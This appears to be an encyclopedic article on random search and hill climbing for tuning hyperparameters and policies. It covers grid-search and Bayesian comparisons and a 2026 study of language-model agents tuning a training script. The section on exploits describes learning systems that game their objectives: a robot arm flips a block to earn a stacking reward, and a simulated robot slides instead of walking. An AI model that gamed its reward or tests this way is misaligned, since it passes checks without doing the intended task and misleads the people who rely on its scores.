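# Random search and hill climbing for hyperparameters and policies, and the exploits they find

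## How a search loop tunes numbers against a score

Random search and hill climbing are simple optimisation methods that look for the numbers that make a measured score as high as possible. In both, a program repeatedly proposes a set of numbers, measures its score, and keeps it if it beats the best set so far. In machine learning, people use these loops to choose the settings of a learning algorithm, such as how fast a neural network adjusts itself during training, and to find the numbers inside a controller that makes a simulated robot walk. The loops take a few lines to write and will run on problems where more refined methods lack the information they need. But they raise whatever score the program measures, which is not always what its designers wanted. For example, a search for a walking robot can produce one that earns its score by sliding along the ground.

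A set of proposed numbers is a *candidate*. The loop measures each candidate's *objective*, or score, and each measurement is an *evaluation*, or trial. Evaluations usually take up nearly all the computing time, so researchers measure how much computing a search uses by counting its evaluations.

The user has to supply a range for each number and a procedure that returns a score. Unlike *gradient methods*, the loop does not need derivatives, the rates at which the score changes as each number changes. Gradient methods either compute derivatives exactly, as backpropagation does for neural networks, or estimate them from an agent's sampled actions or from random perturbations of the numbers. Optimisation that uses only the measured scores is called *black-box search*.

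A gradient method is normally the better choice when accurate derivatives are available. Kolda, Lewis and Torczon (2003), in *Optimization by Direct Search*, recommend trying one first on any unconstrained problem with such derivatives, even though their review defends derivative-free methods. They see a role for black-box search when the score comes from a long computer simulation. Several programs may have to run in sequence to produce one number, the source code may be proprietary, and the computed score may be jagged even where the underlying physics is smooth. Devroye and Krzyzak (2002), in *Random Search Under Additive Noise*, describe random search as nearly the best method when the objective is discontinuous, has many peaks and depends on many variables, and possibly the worst when it is smooth with a single peak.

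The approach is about as old as the digital computer. Davidon (1991), in *Variable Metric Method for Minimization*, recalls how the physicists Enrico Fermi and Nicholas Metropolis used the Maniac, an early computer at Los Alamos, to fit theoretical parameters to measurements of scattered particles. They varied one parameter at a time by a fixed step, and when no step up or down improved the fit, they halved the step and repeated the process. Davidon and his colleagues later fitted six parameters the same way at Argonne National Laboratory; he calls it "slow but sure". In 1953 R. L. Anderson reviewed ways of finding the best operating conditions for an experiment, and Solis and Wets (1981), in *Minimization by Random Search Techniques*, credit him with first proposing random search. They also name J. Matyas, who published his method in 1965, as the first to prove that such a search converges.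 Mathematicians had largely dropped derivative-free methods by the early 1970s because they were slow and most lacked proofs, but engineers and scientists kept using them.

### Two loops that differ in one line

Random search draws every candidate independently from the same fixed distribution and remembers the best:

```
best = random draw from the ranges
best_score = evaluate(best)
repeat until the evaluations run out:
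    candidate = new random draw from the ranges
    s = evaluate(candidate)
    if s > best_score:
        best = candidate
        best_score = s
return best
```

Hill climbing starts from one candidate and changes it slightly:

```
best = starting point
best_score = evaluate(best)
repeat until the evaluations run out:
    candidate = best + small change
    s = evaluate(candidate)
    if s > best_score:
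        best = candidate
        best_score = s
return best
```

Random search and hill climbing differ only in how they propose the next trial. Random search ignores the results of earlier trials, so a hundred computers can run a hundred trials at once, while hill climbing bases each proposal on what it has kept so far.

The small change can be random or follow a fixed pattern. The Fermi and Metropolis procedure uses a fixed pattern, and Kolda and colleagues call it compass search. With two numbers to tune, the search tries a step east, west, north and south, and moves to a point that improves the score. If no step improves the score, it halves the step length and tries again.

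An evolution strategy is hill climbing with a population. It perturbs one list of numbers many times, scores each perturbed copy, and moves the list towards the perturbations that scored best. The older form, which Devroye and Krzyzak trace to Germany in the 1970s, holds several lists at once, generates a group of trial lists from them, and keeps the best few as the next parents.

Solis and Wets, like Devroye and Krzyzak, use "random search" for either loop, adding "local" when the proposals stay near the current best. In work on hyperparameters, the term usually means only the first loop.

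### Settings and controllers

A *hyperparameter* is a setting chosen before or outside training, such as a learning rate or the width of a network. To score one candidate, the program has to train an entire model with those settings and then measure its performance, usually on *validation data*, which are examples kept out of training and used to compare candidates. Because the search picks its winner by validation score, a fair estimate of the winner's performance requires a separate *held-out evaluation* on data, random seeds or tests that the search never used.

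A *policy* is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. It is usually a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. For a robot, the function might take joint angles and speeds as input and output motor forces. *Reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. When a black-box loop searches for policy weights, each evaluation is an *episode*, a single run from a starting position until the robot falls or time runs out, and the score is the total reward. Many such experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator that computes how jointed bodies move and the forces where they touch.

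The same loop can take very different amounts of time. If each evaluation is a two-hour training run in a hyperparameter search and a one-second episode in a policy search, sixty evaluations take five days of computing for the hyperparameters and one minute for the policy. But a hyperparameter search may have only a handful of numbers to set, while a policy can have thousands of weights or more.

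### What 59 random draws buy

Suppose that 5% of the search space is good enough for the purpose at hand. One random draw misses that part with probability 0.95. The draws are independent, so all n of them miss with probability 0.95^n, and at least one hits with probability

1 − 0.95^n.

If each random draw has a 5% chance of landing in the acceptable region, ten draws give a 40% chance of at least one hit, twenty give 64%, and 59 give just over 95%. Brooks (1958), in *A Discussion of Random Methods for Seeking Maxima*, showed that elementary probability of this kind gives an exact number of trials for a large class of experiments. Solis and Wets give the general rule that if each draw lands in the acceptable region with probability at least m, then ln β / ln(1 − m) draws, rounded up, reduce the chance of missing it to β or less. With m and β both at 0.05, the formula gives 58.4, which rounds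 up to 59.

This calculation does not depend on the number of dimensions, meaning the number of values to tune. Fifty-nine draws suffice for two hyperparameters or for two hundred, provided that 5% of the space is still good enough. But the acceptable share can shrink quickly as dimensions are added. If a candidate is acceptable only when every one of its values falls in the right fifth of its range, the acceptable share is 20% with one value, 4% with two, and 0.032% with five. At 0.032%, the same 95% chance takes more than 9,300 draws. Solis and Wets remark that people seldom know a lower bound for m, at least in the situations where they resort to random search.

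The share also depends on the distribution the program draws from, so "5% of the space" means 5% as measured by that distribution. For a learning rate between 0.0001 and 1, uniform draws put about 90% of the trials above 0.1, while draws that are uniform on a logarithmic scale put a quarter of them in each factor of ten. If the useful values lie between 0.001 and 0.01, uniform draws hit them less than 1% of the time and logarithmic draws hit them 25% of the time.

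The best of 59 random draws has a 95% chance of lying in the top 5% of what the distribution can produce. This guarantee covers the candidate's rank, but not its score or how close it is to the optimum. Devroye and Krzyzak show more generally that after n draws, the fraction of the space that would beat the best candidate found is on the order of 1/n, whatever the objective. They call this universality "both appealing and limiting". If only one setting in a thousand lets a network train at all, almost all of the top 5% are failures, and the best of 59 draws will very probably be one of them. Random draws may also never find the best point if it occupies too little of the space. Solis and Wets, who minimise rather than maximise, give the example of a function equal to x² everywhere except at x = 1, where it drops to −10. Unless the search tests exactly 1, it will settle near zero and miss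 the −10. Real objectives are rarely this extreme, but a search with any practical number of draws can miss a narrow peak in many dimensions in much the same way.

### Climbing, step by step

Hill climbing spends its evaluations near what already works. Take the objective

f(x, y) = −(x − 3)² − (y + 1)²,

a single smooth hill whose top, with score 0, lies at (3, −1). The loop knows nothing of this formula and sees only scores. It starts at (0, 0) and changes one number by 1 at a time.

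| Candidate | Score | Best score before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −10 | none | starting point |
| (1, 0) | −5 | −10 | keep |
| (1, 1) | −8 | −5 | reject |
| (1, −1) | −4 | −5 | keep |

Two more good proposals, (2, −1) and then (3, −1), would take the search to the maximum, where every change lowers the score. Each rejected proposal also uses an evaluation. A gradient method would have had the uphill direction from the first point, because the gradient of f at (0, 0) points towards larger x and smaller y.

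Step length matters a great deal even on this easy hill. With steps of 0.01, the loop needs 400 accepted moves to reach the top instead of four. With steps of 7, it never leaves the start, because all four moves from (0, 0) land on lower ground, either past the top or further away from it. Practical versions therefore adjust the step during the search. In the algorithms that Solis and Wets tested, a run of five successes doubles the step, a run of three failures halves it, and the search stops when the step falls below a set limit. Devroye and Krzyzak report another rule of thumb from several publications, which is to tune the step so that about one proposal in five succeeds. A much higher success rate suggests that the steps are too short, and a much lower one suggests that the loop keeps overshooting.

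When the step size is controlled, local search copes with extra dimensions far better than independent random sampling does, at least on a smooth function. Solis and Wets ran their algorithms on a sum of squares, stopping once the search came within 0.001 of the minimum. The average number of evaluations grew in proportion to the number of dimensions, at about 40 per dimension in one set of runs. Independent sampling can't match this because the fraction of the space within a fixed small distance of the optimum shrinks rapidly as dimensions are added.

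Hill climbing can stop at a *local optimum*, a point that scores higher than everything in its neighbourhood but not everything in the space. Suppose a range from 0 to 10 has a low hill at 2, a valley at 5 and a higher hill at 8. A loop that starts at 1 and takes small steps climbs to 2 and stays there, because any route to the higher hill begins with a worse score and the loop rejects worse scores. Solis and Wets observe that for each local method they reviewed, it is easy to construct an objective that traps it.

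One remedy, used in simulated annealing, is to accept a worse point now and then. A simpler one is to start again elsewhere. On the two-hill range, a random starting point has an even chance of lying on the slope of the higher hill, so the chance that five independent starts all miss it is 1 in 32. In Solis and Wets's experiments, the method that found the true minimum with the least work on average combined the two loops, drawing starting points at random over the whole space and running a local search from each.

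Scores are also often noisy. Training the same network twice with different random initial weights gives different validation scores, and a robot's episode may end sooner if it starts from a slightly different posture. If each measured score in the example above can be off by a few points, the candidate (1, 1), whose true score is −8, might get −4 on a lucky trial. If the loop tries it before (1, 0), it stores the −4 and later rejects (1, 0), which is better but has a measured score of −5.

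Averaging four readings of each candidate halves the typical error but takes four times as many evaluations. Devroye and Krzyzak note that too few repetitions leave the comparison inaccurate, while too many waste evaluations that could have gone to new candidates. They also show that random search with a single noisy reading per point can still converge if extreme errors are rare enough, as they are under the normal distribution. However, that result applies to an unlimited number of trials, and a hyperparameter search may have only sixty.

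### When a high score is an exploit

Designers choose an objective to stand for their *intended goal*. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, give the example of a legged robot. The goal is a stable gait, and an obvious score (called a fitness function in work on evolutionary algorithms) is the distance the robot walks before it falls. That distance is an imperfect measure of how stable the gait is.

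An *exploit* is a candidate that scores well through a fault or gap in the objective, the simulator or the test, without serving the intended goal. It is also called reward hacking or specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks. The arm learned by reinforcement learning, not by either of the loops above, but any method that raises the score can find a gap like this because the gap is in the score itself. To close it, the designers would also have had to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line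 up with the top of the blue block. Such conditions are easy to leave out because people don't think about them when they stack blocks.

In the Lego task, the physics worked but the reward was wrong. The simulator can also be at fault, as with the sliding robot, which was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together in a way that let it glide.

A surprising solution isn't necessarily an exploit. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the flipped block with Move 37, which astonished expert Go players when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played it in its second game against Lee Sedol. Nobody had foreseen the move, but it helped AlphaGo win by the rules of Go, which is what the designers wanted. Lehman and colleagues draw a similar distinction in a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. The cases fell roughly into four groups: scores that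 measured something other than the researcher supposed, bugs that the search uncovered and used, solutions that went beyond what the researcher thought possible, and solutions that resembled living things. The exploits are in the first two groups, but all four contain surprises. Surprise can't be used to identify exploits because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, it depends on what the experimenter expected.

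Whether a behaviour is an exploit or a welcome surprise depends on what the designers intended, so the same behaviour can be either. Krakovna and colleagues use Atari games as an example. A researcher who wants to know how well an algorithm can raise a given score may count a loophole in the game as a success, but one who wants an agent that does the task as people understand it will not. Krakovna and colleagues place exploits and welcome surprises on a single spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to tell them apart. One difficulty is that designers often have no explicit intention about a behaviour until they see it. The paper says that the false assumptions behind a bad specification are mostly "details that simply never occurred to the designer".

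## Random search against grid search for neural networks

In the early 2010s most researchers chose hyperparameters by hand, by grid search, or both. In a *grid search*, the researcher lists a few values for each setting and the program tries every combination. With five values per setting, two settings require 25 trials and seven require 78,125. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, proposed drawing each trial at random from the same ranges instead. They conceded that it might look strange to recommend such a crude method when the literature was full of sophisticated ones. Their paper made random search the standard baseline for hyperparameter research.

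### Why a grid wastes trials

Their argument relies on *low effective dimensionality*, which means that a model's score depends strongly on a few of its settings and hardly at all on the others. With two settings x and y, for example, the score f(x, y) is approximately g(x), a function of x alone.

Suppose that two settings, x and y, both run from 0 to 1, only x matters, and there is time for nine trials. A 3 by 3 grid might use the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for each setting. Each value of x is then used three times, and the repeats add almost no information because they differ only in y. Nine random draws give nine different values of x. If the good values of x fill a band one tenth of the range wide, there is a 61% chance that at least one random draw lands in it (1 − 0.9⁹), wherever the band lies. The grid hits the band in only about a third of its possible positions. For example, a band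 from 0.6 to 0.7 falls between two columns of the grid, and finer steps in y would not help.

The gap widens as settings are added. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a search with 60 trials and six settings, where a grid can try about two values per setting and random search tries 60.

A researcher who knew which settings mattered could build a good grid on those alone. If every setting matters about equally, a grid covers the space slightly more evenly than random draws do. Bergstra and Bengio checked both situations in a simulation where the search had to hit a target filling 1% of a space with three or five dimensions. When the target was a cube, a few grids did better than every other method, though most did worse. When the target was a box of random proportions, often long along some axes and thin along others, no grid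 was competitive, because a long, thin box lined up with the grid tends to contain several grid points or none. Sobol sequences spread points more evenly than random draws and beat them by a few percentage points.

### Eight random trials against a hundred on a grid

For a test on real networks, Bergstra and Bengio reused eight data sets of small images from a 2007 study. In that study, Hugo Larochelle and colleagues had tuned neural networks with grids averaging 100 trials per data set. In five of the data sets, the network has to recognise handwritten digits, some of them rotated or set against noise or photographs. In the other three, it has to tell tall rectangles from wide ones or convex shapes from non-convex ones.

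The networks had a single hidden layer and seven settings, including the learning rate, the number of hidden units and the strength of a penalty on large weights. Bergstra and Bengio drew settings from roughly the same ranges as the grids. Because the draws were independent, they could regroup one large experiment into many small ones to see how much luck matters in a search of a given size. For example, 256 trials also count as 32 separate searches of eight trials each.

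Random searches of eight trials matched or beat the grid searches of about 100 trials. Bergstra and Bengio then enlarged the space to nine settings by adding ways of preprocessing the images, which the 2007 grids had left out. Many of these made the networks worse, and random search needed 32 trials to beat the grid consistently. With 64 or more trials, it found better networks than searches of the smaller space had found. Adding four levels of one preprocessing method to the grids would have raised their average size to 500 trials.

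To find out why so few trials sufficed, Bergstra and Bengio fitted a statistical model that estimates how sharply the score changes with each setting. Between one and four of the seven settings mattered, depending on the data set, and the learning rate always did. The weight penalty mattered for convex shapes and rotated digits, the number of hidden units for plain rectangles, and the schedule for lowering the learning rate for rectangles filled with photographs. On data sets with only one or two important settings, two random trials often did reasonably well, while those with three or four took at least eight. A grid with four values for each of four settings needs 256 trials, and those four settings may not be the ones that matter on the next data set.

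These results all come from one family of small networks and one earlier set of grids, so the ratio of eight to a hundred may not hold elsewhere, but the geometric argument does not depend on it.

### Thirty-two settings and an expert

The second experiment tested random search against a stronger method for tuning *deep belief networks*. These networks first learn the structure of unlabelled images, one layer at a time, and then train as classifiers. The three-layer version had 32 settings, eight for the whole network and eight for each layer. Even two values per setting would make more than four billion combinations, so Larochelle's team had alternated between small grids and their own judgement, looking at each batch of results before choosing the next trials. They used an average of 41 trials per data set and applied what they learned on one data set to others.

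Bergstra and Bengio ran 128 random trials on each data set, about three times as many as the hand tuning had used. Compared with the hand-tuned three-layer networks, random search found a better model on one data set, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. (The paper's abstract mentions seven data sets, but its results cover eight.) Even with 64 trials per search, the results varied a good deal between searches, a sign that the best settings filled only a small part of the space. Bergstra and Bengio credited the expert's advantage to learning from earlier trials, and named adaptive methods as the most promising direction.

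### Learning from earlier trials

*Bayesian optimisation* automates what the expert did. After a few initial trials, the program fits a *surrogate*, a quick-to-run statistical model that predicts any candidate's score and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. An *acquisition function* combines the two to rate how worthwhile it would be to try each candidate. The program evaluates the candidate with the highest rating, adds the result to its data, refits the surrogate and repeats.

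A common acquisition function is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, with any shortfall counted as zero. Suppose the best accuracy so far is 91%. The surrogate predicts 90% for candidate A, with a standard deviation of half a point, and 89% for candidate B, with a standard deviation of three points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected improvement is about 0.004 points for A and 0.45 points for B. The program tries B, despite its lower predicted score, because the surrogate's predictions are less certain in that region.

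In *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011), Bergstra and other colleagues had already tried two methods based on expected improvement alongside random search. One of the two, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), is still in use.

### Stopping bad trials early

Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, kept the random draws and saved time elsewhere. Most bad settings look bad long before training ends, so a program that drops them early can afford many more draws. Their starting point was an existing procedure called *successive halving*: train all the candidates briefly, throw out the worse half, train the survivors for longer, and repeat until one remains. In their own examples they keep the best third each time. With a limit of 81 epochs (passes through the training data) per candidate, the schedule looks like this:

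| Candidates in the round | Epochs for each | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 epochs even if every round trains from scratch. Plain random search would use the same 405 epochs to train five candidates.

The first cut can remove a good candidate, because a network with a low learning rate improves slowly and may look poor after one epoch, yet finish ahead of the others. Nobody knows in advance how early it is safe to cut, so *Hyperband* runs successive halving several times with different schedules. In this example, the next three runs start with 27, 9 and 6 candidates and make their first cuts after 3, 9 and 27 epochs, respectively. The last run trains five candidates for 81 epochs each without any cuts, which makes it random search.

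Li and colleagues tested Hyperband by tuning eight settings of an image-recognition network on three data sets, giving each method enough compute to train 50 networks fully. Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search. It beat the standard Bayesian methods by a wide margin on two data sets. On the third, the standard Bayesian methods were competitive, and a Bayesian method with its own early stopping did better than Hyperband.

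Li and colleagues' largest comparison covered 117 data sets. Each search had one hour per data set to choose among 15 kinds of classifier and various ways of preparing the data, with 110 settings in all. Given equal time, two Bayesian methods, TPE and SMAC, ranked ahead of random search on test error. With twice the time, random search ranked first, ahead of both Bayesian methods and Hyperband. Hyperband gained little because many of the models trained in seconds, so starting them up took much of the time. On nearly every data set, each method's test error was within half a percentage point of random search's. In a web post also called *Hyperband*, Jamieson concluded that the Bayesian methods were perhaps consistently better than random sampling, but only by a negligible amount.

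### The 2020 challenge

In a 2020 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Bayesian optimization outperformed random search at tuning hyperparameters. The organisers, Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, reported the results in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (2021). They wanted to change how researchers tune, and cited a survey of papers from two major conferences in which most authors tuned their models, but only 6% or 7% of the papers used anything other than manual, grid or random search.

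Each entry was a program that tuned standard models on 60 hidden problems. For each problem, it made 16 rounds of eight guesses, or 128 evaluations, and saw the scores after every round. The organisers rescaled the results so that 0 stands for the average single random guess and 100 for the best known setting. They also calculated how many random draws would match each entry. Of the 65 teams, 61 beat random search, and all of the top 20 used a surrogate model.

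| Method | Score | Random draws needed to match it | Multiple of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Noah's Ark Lab (winner) | 93.5 | 15,512 | 121 |
| TuRBO (best of the supplied examples) | 88.9 | 2,756 | 21.5 |
| Hyperopt (uses TPE) | 82.4 | 477 | 3.7 |
| Nevergrad (1+1) | 80.0 | 288 | 2.3 |
| Random search | 75.8 | 128 | 1 |

Nevergrad's (1+1) method, an evolution strategy with one parent and one offspring, is closely related to the hill-climbing loop. It did as well as random search given a little more than twice as many draws. The second-placed team, from NVIDIA, took half its guesses from TuRBO and half from another free package, Scikit-Optimize. The mixture scored 92.9, while neither package alone reached 89. Turner and colleagues suggest that mixing methods protects a search on problems where one of them makes little progress.

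### Why the two comparisons disagree

The two comparisons disagree partly because they tested different methods. Li and colleagues ran TPE and SMAC with their default settings, whereas the challenge winners had built and refined new combinations over three months. To match TPE, which both comparisons included, random search needed less than twice the time in the first and 3.7 times as many draws in the second. Those figures are much closer to each other than to 121.

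The search spaces also differed. The search space for the 117 data sets had 110 settings, though Jamieson puts the effective number at about 15. In the challenge, each model had its own short list of settings, and the example Turner and colleagues print has three. A surrogate can learn a small space from 128 evaluations far more easily than a large one, and Li and colleagues note that standard Bayesian methods do about as well as random search when there are many dimensions.

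The two evaluations also scored methods differently. The challenge used validation performance, which the programs were optimizing, while Li and colleagues used separate test data. On the test data, the Bayesian methods' lead over Hyperband shrank, a sign of overfitting to the validation set. The challenge fixed the number of evaluations, while Li and colleagues fixed the time. The challenge also did not allow early stopping, so it did not test Hyperband's main idea.

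A small gain in accuracy can also take many times as many random draws, because random search has to roughly double its draws to halve the share of the space that still beats its best candidate. The winner of the challenge led random search by about 18 points on the rescaled range. That lead is about a third of a percentage point of accuracy if a single random guess typically falls two percentage points short of the best known setting, and 3.5 percentage points if it falls 20 short. "121 times as efficient" and "within half a percentage point" can therefore both be true, and which matters more depends on how much time and compute a trial takes and how valuable a small improvement is.

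### Where random search stands now

BOHB, a 2018 method, combines the two improvements. Hyperband sets how many candidates to train and for how long, and a surrogate model gradually replaces random draws for choosing them (*Hyperparameter optimization in deep multi-target prediction*, 2022). *GraphBench* (2025), a test suite for networks that learn from graphs, uses a tuner based on BOHB with 60 trials per run. It describes ordinary Bayesian optimisation as vastly more efficient than random search, but still requiring too much compute when every candidate must be trained to completion.

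In *carps*, the broadest recent benchmark of tuning methods, Benjamins, Graf and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,336 tasks and 28 variants of nine families of optimiser. They say model-based and population-based methods use trials more efficiently than random search, and they repeat Bergstra and Bengio's advice against grid search.

On tabular data, the strongest recent result against random search comes from a fixed list of configurations. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) picked 200 configurations in advance by testing candidates on synthetic data sets. On average, trying those 200 gave better results than a random search over 4,000. Random search did best with 500 to 750 configurations and then got slightly worse, because the larger searches overfitted the validation data.

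Random search is still in everyday use, especially in studies that are not about tuning. *TabPFN-MT* (2026) tuned each competing model with just 25 random trials because the comparison covered 150 data sets. Random search is also still the usual baseline for new tuners. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) includes it among five methods for tuning the training of language models on human preferences, and *Importance-Aware Scheduling for High-Dimensional Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) runs it as a baseline in the software that scored the 2020 challenge.

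Many published models get less tuning than that. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether language-model agents can improve on published scientific models, examined how the original researchers set the hyperparameters of 20 such models. Seven were tuned by grid, random or Bayesian search, three were tuned on validation data in other ways, and ten used fixed values.

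## Classical search against language-model agents on one tuning task

A language model can also propose the trials. In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published *autoresearch*, in which a coding agent (a language model that edits and runs files) tries to improve the script that trains a much smaller language model. The small model comes from Karpathy's nanochat project and has about 50 million weights. After each edit, it trains for five minutes on one GPU. If it scores better than every earlier version, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, the agent restores the best script so far and tries a different edit.

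The score is *validation bits per byte*, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. A model that scores 1 gives the correct next byte a geometric mean probability of one half. The agent may change anything in the training script, including the model's design, but not the file that holds the data and the scoring code.

This is hill climbing in which a language model's edit replaces the small random change. The model can read the script and the results of earlier trials before it proposes an edit. Karpathy's launch post, quoted on the website Garry's List, describes an agent that saves versions of the script as it finds better settings.

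Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated tuning that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years. Fortune (2026) reported the criticism and pointed out that AutoML has no agent that can read research papers and form hypotheses about what to change. An experiment can test whether those hypotheses lead to better settings than a statistical method finds.

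### Nine methods on the same script

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tests nine search methods on Karpathy's task. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, enough for 288 full five-minute runs, and the team repeated every search with three random seeds. Every search started from Karpathy's default script, which scores about 0.991.

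The classical methods need a fixed list of settings. To keep human judgement out of the choice, Ferreira and colleagues used a program to extract all 14 constants that the script defines in capital letters, but they set the ranges by hand. The constants cover the model's depth and width, the size of its attention heads, two batch sizes, four learning rates, weight decay, three numbers that shape the learning-rate schedule, and the pattern of long and short attention windows.

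Four of the methods are classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, which uses a set of decision trees as its surrogate. Another four rely on a language model. One is an agent that rewrites the training script, as in autoresearch, and another is an agent that may only choose values for the 14 settings. The other two are versions of LLAMBO, in which a language model replaces the surrogate in Bayesian optimisation. The ninth method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. The main runs used Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, and the team reran the code-editing agent and Centaur with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

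Many combinations of settings need more memory than the 80 gigabytes allowed, and those runs crash. Ferreira and colleagues recorded each crash as a score of 100, far worse than any real result. A crashed run took less than 30 seconds, so a method with many crashes got through more trials in its 24 hours.

### How TPE and CMA-ES learn from past trials

TPE splits the finished trials by score into a good group and the rest. For each group it estimates a density, a smooth curve that is high where the group has many trials. It then draws candidates from the good group's density and tries the one with the highest ratio of that density to the other group's.

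Suppose 40 trials have finished and the best ten form the good group. Six of those ten used a depth between 8 and 10, compared with three of the other thirty, so the shares are 60% and 10%, a ratio of 6. For depths above 18, the shares are 10% and 40%, a ratio of 0.25. TPE will therefore mostly propose depths between 8 and 10. Crashed runs always go in the other group, so TPE soon moves away from settings that run out of memory.

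CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, draws its candidates from a normal distribution in as many dimensions as there are settings:

x = m + σz

Here m is the centre of the distribution, σ is the overall step size, and z is a random vector whose covariance matrix C gives the distribution its shape. After each round of trials, the method moves m towards the best candidates and stretches C along the directions that led to them. It raises σ when successive moves of the centre point the same way and lowers it when they cancel out. For example, if deep models fit in memory only with small batches, the distribution can become a long, tilted ellipse that follows this trade-off. TPE in its usual form models each setting separately, so it would not capture the trade-off.

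### Who found the best settings

The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the best scores from the three runs. The last column gives the average distance between consecutive trials, with each numerical setting rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Best score (lower is better) | Trials per run | Out of memory | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 340 | 17% | 0.499 |
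| Centaur, Qwen 27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 334 | 15% | 0.341 |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 317 | 11% | 0.413 |
| Code-editing agent, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 302 | 5% | – |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 431 | 36% | 0.369 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 336 | 16% | 0.580 |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen 27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 324 | 12% | – |
| LLAMBO, as in its original paper, Qwen 27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 496 | 48% | 1.218 |
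| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 568 | 56% | 1.382 |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version, Qwen 27B | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 629 | 61% | 1.130 |
| Agent limited to the 14 settings, Qwen 27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 289 | 1% | 0.057 |

The whole range is narrow. Going from 0.991 to 0.9739 raises the average probability of the correct next byte from 50.3% to 50.9%.

Within the 14 settings, the three classical methods that learn from past trials beat every method that relied on a language model alone. TPE's lead over random search is about five times the spread of either method's results, so it is unlikely to be luck. The agent limited to the 14 settings barely improved on the default and did worse than random search. Its average step was a seventh the size of TPE's, and hill climbers commonly fail in the same way, by taking steps that are too short.

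The code-editing agent did much better, but only with a capable model. It scored 0.9910 with a 0.8-billion-weight Qwen model, no better than the default. It reached 0.9814 with the 27-billion version, but the classical methods found equally good settings about four times faster. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, failed to write working code in 87% to 94% of its trials.

The agent came within 0.0002 of TPE when it used Opus 4.6. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that it still falls short, but the difference is about a tenth of TPE's spread, and three runs are too few to tell which is better.

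### Crashes and diversity

Ferreira and colleagues argue that avoiding crashes mattered more than trying a wide variety of settings. Random search and both versions of LLAMBO had the most varied trials, but about half or more of those trials crashed, and all three methods finished well behind TPE and CMA-ES.

The crashes took little time, however. Random search had about 318 per 24-hour search, which at 30 seconds each took less than three hours, and it still completed about 250 training runs, compared with TPE's 280. Most of the gap must therefore come from the quality of the completed runs. The search ranges probably explain part of it. A uniform draw for depth averages 14, while the default is 8, and a bigger model takes fewer training steps in five minutes even when it fits in memory. A low crash rate may then be mainly a sign that a method has learned which region to search.

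Two rows of the table also fit the argument poorly. SMAC ran out of memory in 36% of its trials and still nearly matched TPE, while the agent limited to the 14 settings almost never crashed and came last.

Ferreira and colleagues also take the crash rates as evidence that small and mid-sized language models lose track of earlier results. The original LLAMBO had access to its failed trials and still crashed 48% of the time. The Optuna version provides weaker evidence because it hides failed trials from the surrogate.

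### Centaur

Classical methods use no information about language models beyond the scores, and the language models tested were poor at keeping track of a search. Centaur is designed to address both weaknesses. CMA-ES proposes a candidate for every trial. In 30% of the trials, Centaur gives a language model that proposal, along with CMA-ES's centre, step size and covariance matrix, the five best settings so far and the last 20 trials. The language model may replace the proposal, and the Qwen models almost always did. CMA-ES then updates from the result, whether or not the language model replaced its proposal.

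In one trial, CMA-ES suggested long attention windows in every layer and batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed the windows to short ones, which need less memory, and rounded the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware. It also raised one of the learning rates. The revised configuration set a new best score for that run.

Such examples make the language model look more useful than the counts do. In the same run, it proposed 32% of the trials but only 25% of the improvements, so its proposals succeeded somewhat less often than those of CMA-ES. It may still have made the results more consistent. The three CMA-ES runs ended between 0.9741 and 0.9829, and adding Qwen 27B cut the standard deviation from 0.0036 to 0.0005. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the language model keeps an unlucky run from drifting.

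Centaur with Opus 4.6 had the best average, 0.0029 ahead of TPE, or about one and a half times TPE's spread. With three runs each, that lead is only suggestive. The choice of language model may matter less than it seems. When the 0.8-billion-parameter model proposed 10% of the trials instead of 30%, Centaur scored 0.9744, nearly level with Opus, although that score was the best of five proportions tried and came from two runs. When either Qwen model proposed 80% of the trials, Centaur did worse than CMA-ES alone.

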